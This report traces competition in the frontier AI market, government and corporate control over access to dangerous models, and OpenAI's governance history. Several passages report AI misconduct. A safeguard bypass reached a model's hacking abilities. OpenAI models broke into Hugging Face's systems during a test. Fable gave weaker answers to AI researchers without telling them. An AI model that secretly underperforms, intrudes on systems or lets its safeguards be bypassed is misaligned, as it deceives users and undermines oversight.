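In Teece's terms, distillation loosens appropriability, because selling a model also gives away some of what makes it valuable. But a follower can't start until it has access to the new model, and it needs enough compute to train and run its own. Copying answers also doesn't by itself produce a model better than the original. Companies can make distillation harder by restricting who can buy a model. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified, so rivals will find it harder to learn from those models than from ones on general sale.

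### Falling prices and expensive tasks

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a given test score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, work that cost $10 one year would cost 20 cents the next.

Customers who want the best results may not see their bills fall at all. Companies charge per token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and newer models can produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. The customer pays for those tokens too. The table sets list prices, as ITHome gave them in late November, beside what Artificial Analysis paid in October to run each model at its highest effort:

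| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $10.04 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $6.24 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.27 | 55 |

Astra charged two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5 but cost less per task, presumably because it used far fewer tokens. Sol scored three points below Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. Opus 5.5 cost 98 cents per task at its lowest effort setting, but its score fell to 35.

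So the price of what models could do last year can collapse while the price of this year's best work stays high. Customers also can't tell from the price list which model is cheaper, and they may have to test several on their own work. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable models by a fifth in November, but some low prices are temporary. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at a price that was due to double on 1 December.

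### Applications

ChatGPT is still the largest chatbot, but the web analytics company Similarweb estimated that its share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to 65% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 6% to over 20%. These figures leave out phone apps. Google can promote Gemini to users of its search engine, browser and phones, which is why the judge in the search case restricted how it distributes Gemini.

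Anthropic may already have overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and that OpenAI's share had dropped from 50% to 27%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and based its estimate partly on a survey, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Independent applications have a different problem, because their suppliers often compete with them. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, lets users choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, whose xAI competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Losing one supplier is a nuisance for an application that can offer Claude or Gemini instead, but it could put the application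 out of business if only one company had a good enough model.

### Revenue and shared owners

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing very quickly, but neither has published audited accounts for 2026. Their figures are mostly annualised, which means that somebody has taken recent revenue and worked out what a full year at that rate would bring:

| Company | Period | Annualised revenue | Origin of the figure |
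|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Its finance chief, in Sherwood News |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | The same |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | The Business Times |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, in Reuters |

The two OpenAI figures for 2026 are only seven weeks apart, so they may not measure the same thing. If the August figures are right, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in the summer, which few people would have predicted two years earlier. At the highest of these rates, the two companies together would take in about $34 billion in three months. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was more than three times that. Quarterly results are usually unaudited too, but a listed company has to follow accounting rules and is liable for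 false statements. For now, Nvidia, which owns a scarce complementary asset, earns more than the companies that build the models, as Catalini expects.

Many of these companies also own parts of one another. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, although Google's models compete with Anthropic's. In 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in chip design, agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares almost for free as OpenAI bought and installed AMD chips. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for about $13 billion.

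Such deals helped two young companies pay for enormous amounts of computing, which has probably kept more competitors in the market. They also make the revenue figures harder to interpret, because some of the money that a cloud company or chipmaker invests comes back to it as sales. An investor may also compete less aggressively against a company it partly owns.

### Natural monopoly with low prices

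A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether the market for the most capable AI models could become one. One company can spread the large fixed cost of training a model over many customers. It can also spread that cost over many industries, because the same model can edit text, write code and help with medical diagnosis.

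*Neural Network Effects* (2024), the economist Korinek's research summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that rate, a company needs about 17 times as much compute every two years to stay at the frontier. Chips improve much more slowly than that, so fewer and fewer companies can afford to continue.

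Yet Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in the market in October 2024. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92% since GPT-4's release. Some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs.

Both things can be true because a company can't recover its training costs by refusing to sell. Suppose two companies have each spent $5 billion on equally good models, which cost $2 per million tokens to run. If both charge $4, either can win the other's customers by charging $3.90. They keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2, and neither recovers its $5 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers benefit for as long as investors will pay for the next model. Once one company's investors give up, the other can raise its price, so a price war may be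 a stage on the way to monopoly.

Prices in late 2026 only partly fit this picture. A million output tokens cost $40 from Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 cents from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and both models had customers. Buyers evidently don't regard the models as interchangeable, so a company with a better model can charge well above its running costs, at least until a competitor matches it.

Korinek and Vipra also worry about tipping, where a market moves suddenly towards one or two sellers. They think that network effects are weaker for AI models than for social media, but that user data could improve the most popular model and people may stay with a system they know. Neither force seems to have been strong enough to protect a leader since 2024. ChatGPT had the most users and the best-known name throughout, but OpenAI still lost the lead in models several times. Korinek and Vipra's third route to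 tipping is that a company could use its best AI to build the next one faster than its rivals can, but this has had much less time to show up in the data.

### What competition authorities have found

Regulators have mostly described risks in the market for AI models and have rarely found that a company broke the law. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the AI developers, who had to spend a large part of the money on their partners' services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, reduce other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

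Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia by April 2024. It then reviewed three partnerships under merger law and decided each time that it had no power to open a full investigation. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Merger law fits these deals poorly because a minority stake and a long computing contract can make one company heavily dependent on another without a change of ownership.

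In July 2025, the CMA reached a firmer conclusion about cloud services, finding that competition in the British market was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of customers' spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. If switching between AI companies becomes as rare, their market shares could stabilize even if their models stay equally good.

### Rivalry before AI can do the research

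All measurements so far come from a period when people still direct most AI research, and being a few months behind has been a manageable disadvantage. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, four months of progress is about 5 points. If automated research made progress five times faster, four months would be about 23 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Rivals could also find it harder to learn from the leader. If a company's AI did most of its research, the company would have fewer employees who could take its secrets elsewhere. It might also earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access, and then nobody else could distil or test that model. Public rankings could therefore still show a close race after one company had pulled far ahead.

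It's also possible that several companies will automate their research at about the same time, since their models are close now. The rivalry could then continue at a faster pace. Market data from 2024 to 2026 are compatible with either outcome.

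## Who decides who may use an AI system judged dangerous?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved some of the most capable AI models for customers they had vetted, whereas in an ordinary market anyone who can pay may buy what a seller offers. For part of that summer, the US government also had a say in who those customers were. Its earlier attempts to control access to dangerous technologies largely succeeded with nuclear technology and largely failed with encryption.

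### Nuclear technology: the state as owner

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Under the Act, a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the country's fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could work for the Commission under contract, as General Electric did in running the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, but they couldn't own or sell what they made.

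Under the Act, information about making atomic weapons or fissile material, or about using fissile material for power, was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the Commission chose to release it. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies a document. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for making fissile material, and provided compensation for the owners. In 1953 the government paid Enrico Fermi and his colleagues $300,000 for a method of slowing neutrons that they had developed in Italy in the 1930s.

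The Act also ended most exchange of nuclear information with other countries, including allies such as Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain started its own bomb project in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. Close cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958.

In 1954 Congress returned some nuclear technology to private industry, but never weapons. Companies could now own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions, but they had to lease their fuel from the government until a 1964 law let them own it. Nuclear power was still far from an ordinary business. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total.

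### Encryption: software that anyone could copy

American law still treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government readily approved only products with short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, tried enough of them to decrypt a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

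Strong encryption was already available abroad. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the code of a later version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

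American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed strong encryption to take card payments. In January 2000, the government allowed the export of most ordinary encryption products after a single review. The controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption because many companies shipped weak versions to foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that the controls had also left a lasting flaw, because many websites still accepted the old export keys, which attackers could exploit.

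### Why one was easier to control

Secrecy does little to explain why governments could control nuclear weapons more easily than the encryption program PGP. The US government published a general account of the atomic bomb project within days of bombing Hiroshima. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and gave up after similar details appeared elsewhere. Readers still needed fissile material to build a bomb, and it came from enormous plants that governments could find and guard, whereas someone who had PGP's code needed only a computer to use it.

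Ownership also mattered. The government had paid for the bomb and already owned the plants, so the Act took almost nothing from private business. Encryption, by contrast, had thousands of commercial users by the time the controls became controversial.

AI resembles both, depending on how the developer supplies it:

| Technology | What a new user needs | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
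| Atomic bomb | Fissile material from a large plant | The state never hands it over |
| Encryption program | A copy and an ordinary computer | No |
| AI model on its developer's servers | An account | Yes, within hours |
| Open-weight AI model | A copy and enough suitable chips | No |

A model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to control than uranium in one way, because the customer never has a copy of it. But private companies paid for today's models and own them, so a government that wants to control access has to work through those companies or take over their business.

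### Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. Attackers could use such a model to break into computer systems, while defenders could use it to fix the flaws first. Anthropic therefore didn't put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

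Anthropic itself chose who was on the list. Being on it gave defenders of widely used software a head start. It also gave some of the world's largest companies, at least four of them investors in Anthropic, a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. One restriction concerned language-model research rather than hacking. If Fable detected that a user was doing such research, it gave weaker answers without telling them. After protests, Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened but kept the restriction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hold back competitors. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected mainly that Anthropic had assumed the decision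 was its to make. If AI research could speed itself up dangerously, there is a safety reason not to help everyone with it. But the restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving such people access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known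 American use of export controls of this kind.

The order followed a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gained access to Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the report came from Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect. Most of the public detail about the method comes from Anthropic, which had a reason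 to play it down.

Politics may also have played a part. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as if it were a weapon. He also pointed out that the encryption controls had failed.

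On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved American organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, citing Reuters, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic therefore got the order lifted by accepting a continuing government role in its future releases.

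Anthropic didn't object to government control in principle. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts. In June the company had only some verbal evidence and a letter without specific details.

### Who approved the customers?

OpenAI faced a similar demand but received no export order. On 26 June it said that, for now, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, notes that the order called participation voluntary and that officials had not finished developing the framework. Sam Altman said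 he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

In July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. One said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future restricted releases. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new programme in which officials and companies look for software flaws together. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies made all decisions about timing and scope.

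Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight may treat a voluntary request as an order.

### Countries that depend on American models

The British government started to assess what would happen to consumers and businesses if Britain lost access to frontier models. Kahn, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Fable order helped prompt the assessment, because even a short interruption could reduce productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Britain points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. Together these are well under 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

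Ng expects many countries to look for alternatives, as China did with chips after American restrictions and the United States did with rare-earth minerals after Chinese threats. Britain likewise built its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear research in 1946. But Britain needed only one weapon that worked, while a country building its own frontier model would have to keep replacing it, because these models go out of date within months. Open-weight models are a cheaper fallback for countries that have the chips to run them.

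### The open-weights letter

In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Officials considered acting against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation.

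The letter argues that closed models aren't safe just because they are closed. Thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. If everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards. The signatories also defend distillation as a normal way to develop models, which they say officials should not confuse with theft.

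OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but later signed. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Amodei replied in a 27 July post for Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

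His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Whether the weights are public hardly affects that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. His second fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights do add to this risk, because their developer can't monitor users or recall the model. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them.

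Amodei proposed three measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Deter large-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even with an emergency effort. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and said they would have to cover the whole world, including China.

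#### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers. In Teece's terms, all three own complementary assets. If good models are free, customers have more money left for chips and rented computers. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so free competitors threaten its prices.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people at AI companies sincerely held their views on safety (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). He added that the companies lacked strong protection against cheaper rivals just as they were seeking money from the public.

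Amodei's first two measures would help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing could also burden open-weight models most, since a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release but can't recall published weights. But he opposed a ban that he admitted would protect American AI companies. The signatories also had interests at stake, but they had evidence for their concern about single points of failure, because the world had just seen one for nearly three weeks in June. Their weakest claim is that openness makes safeguards better overall. Outside researchers can find flaws in an open-weight model, but anyone with a copy can also remove its safeguards through further training.

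Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the US government had not banned these models or put their developers on its trade blacklist. Restrictions on government purchases and companies' own technical defences against distillation were doing more to counter them.

### The only private company?

The dispute became more personal in August. The technology investor Gavin Baker went on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and repeated a prediction that several people he trusted had attributed to Amodei: "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker thought Anthropic wanted a future in which it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI.

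Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it. Baker later thanked a person called Sholto for correcting the record, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. Nobody has produced a recording or a named witness, so the claim is weak evidence of what Amodei expects, and even weaker evidence of what he wants.

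In a post on X, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not governments regulate it. He attributed this to the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more compute and data, so whoever has the most compute can usually train the best model. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips, roughly the same leading AI companies and perhaps the hardware makers.

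Suppose a developer publishes a model that needs eight chips to run. A university with 80 chips can run ten copies, and a company with 800,000 chips can run 100,000. The company can therefore do 10,000 times as much work with the same model.

This is a good argument that open weights won't make everyone equally powerful, but it is less convincing as an answer to people who fear dependence. The university's ten copies keep working if Anthropic changes its rules or the government issues another order, and the university may need only ten. Chip owners also compete to rent out their chips, so a customer may have more suppliers for computing power than for a closed frontier model.

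Amodei's own answer was regulation. He compared it to the courts, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. In his view, fair procedures reduce the power of the people in charge. He said Anthropic favoured rules that burdened the leading companies and spared smaller ones, citing California's law on frontier AI, which he said exempted companies below a $500 million threshold. He also supported an idea from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

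Sacks replied that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". He mocked the idea of a regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. He had earlier argued that only companies like Anthropic could easily comply with strict rules. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence that they would in AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

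The history of telephones gives Sacks's worry more support, since regulators protected Bell's monopoly for decades. But the lack of a regulator didn't prevent central control in the summer of 2026. Officials in an administration that Sacks had served as AI adviser withdrew one company's models and approved another's customers without a detailed public procedure. A testing agency bound by published rules would at least have had to explain its decisions.

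### Astra and the White House accord

In September the choice of customers was again mostly the developer's. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules. According to Axios, it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI announced the model, it said it planned to widen access through Daybreak, its existing programme for security customers. CNBC had called Daybreak's future doubtful in July.

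Limiting which customers can use a model doesn't deal with every danger. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July during a test inside OpenAI, when no customer was using them.

The White House accord of 29 September focuses on what happens inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the accord as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving it legal force.

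On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

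None of these deadlines concerns who may use a model. The companies own the models and hire their own auditors, which is almost the reverse of the 1946 arrangement, when the government owned the dangerous material and companies worked under its supervision. If a company breaks its promise, the accord itself gives the government no legal penalty to impose.

### Control over chips

The government has much firmer legal powers over hardware. Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because they are scarce, physical and hard to make. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

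The comparison with plutonium is flawed because anyone can rent a chip in another country over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule to stop buyers from avoiding export controls through foreign data centres. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that companies will also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. These restrictions can slow the training of new models abroad, but they can't stop people from running published models on chips they already have.

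### Secret findings about encryption

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. In effect, the two companies and the government agreed among themselves to keep the mathematics secret, whereas the 1946 Act had imposed secrecy on nuclear data by law.

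There is a good case for a delay. The government says the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat, and newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses. Every organisation that switches before an attacker works out the method is safer. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. But American and British officials had set the start of 2031 as their goal for the wider switch, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

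The weaknesses are in mathematics that anyone can study, and the two companies found theirs independently. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on public tests. Open-weight models may be further behind unreleased ones, but the lag would have to be about four years for secrecy to protect organisations that wait until 2031.

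## How has the expectation of a single winner shaped AI companies?

The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all took seriously the possibility that one organisation would build advanced AI first and keep the lead. They wrote rules for who would hold power and who would get the money if that happened, but most of those rules have since changed.

### Somebody other than Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases. The emails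 appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles court exhibits and messages that OpenAI published. Both sides released them during a lawsuit, so the selection may be unfair.

OpenAI's founders had two incompatible ideas about how to prevent a single winner. In March 2016, Greg Brockman argued for spreading AI widely, because many systems of similar ability could keep a bad one in check. But Ilya Sutskever had already written that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. By July 2017, OpenAI was planning to stop Google from winning by becoming the winner itself. Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras.

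That plan needed far more money than donors were giving, so the founders discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control, although he expected to have only about a quarter of the votes once the board grew. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk create one. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018, shortly after telling his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this dispute.

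### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The following year, the company added that it would merge with such a rival even if OpenAI's investors got nothing.

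An ordinary company would not promise this, because second place may still be profitable. A carmaker that falls behind, for example, can cut its prices or sell to different customers. The promise makes sense if second place is worth little and a close race would tempt both sides to neglect safety.

OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would stop competing with a rival that shared its values and was close to building AGI first, and would assist it instead. OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival met those conditions, which would be difficult if the rival worked in secret. The Charter also doesn't cover a race in which three companies all seem about two years away from AGI. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had published new principles without the promise, although the Charter was still on its website that June. Altman also wrote in April that AGI had a "ring of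 power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody had the ring.

### A cap of 100 times

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) set up a company under the nonprofit's control and limited what its first investors could receive to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap would have no effect until returns reached $1 billion:

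| Return on $10 million without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

An investor who made 50 times their money would have kept all of it under the cap, as in an ordinary start-up. Very few investments ever return more than 100 times. Google was one exception. Two venture capital firms invested $25 million in it in 1999, and their stake was worth about $4 billion when Google listed its shares five years later. The cap therefore mattered mainly if OpenAI did at least as well as the most successful companies in history. OpenAI thought it might, and told investors it hoped to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them.

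OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also gives a safety reason for capping shareholders' returns. Without a cap, shareholders might want the company to release something catastrophically dangerous to make even larger profits. The cap removes that temptation for an investor who has already reached it, but an investor who has made only 20 times their money still has reason to press for more.

The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft wasn't part of that round and that later investors would have different caps. Microsoft would also be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, so the founders kept AGI itself, the biggest prize, out of the deal. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum comment that collects public statements, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". The comment also cites press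 reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 10 times the investment would reach 100 times in under 13 years.

### From a cap to a quarter of the shares

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop its caps on investors' profits. In a letter to staff, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies (OpenAI, 2025).

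His description of the market was accurate, but it doesn't explain the change very well. A 100-fold cap doesn't hurt investors if competition keeps OpenAI from becoming enormously valuable. The lower caps on later investors were a bigger obstacle to raising money, and the same letter says OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake of roughly 26% at about $130 billion. The nonprofit will get more shares if the company reaches a set valuation.

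Invented numbers show what the nonprofit gave up and what it gained. Suppose that under the old rules OpenAI owed its investors and staff at most $600 billion in total, and that they came first:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $400 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

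With these numbers, the nonprofit is better off owning shares if the company is worth less than about $810 billion. Above that, the caps would have given it more, and the difference soon becomes huge, though the extra shares would reduce it. OpenAI exchanged most of the public's claim on a winner-takes-all outcome for a surer share of a more ordinary success.

The nonprofit also kept formal control, after OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But formal control had not been enough in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff and Microsoft, which supplied its computing power.

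#### What the courts have decided

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that on 18 May 2026 nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed.

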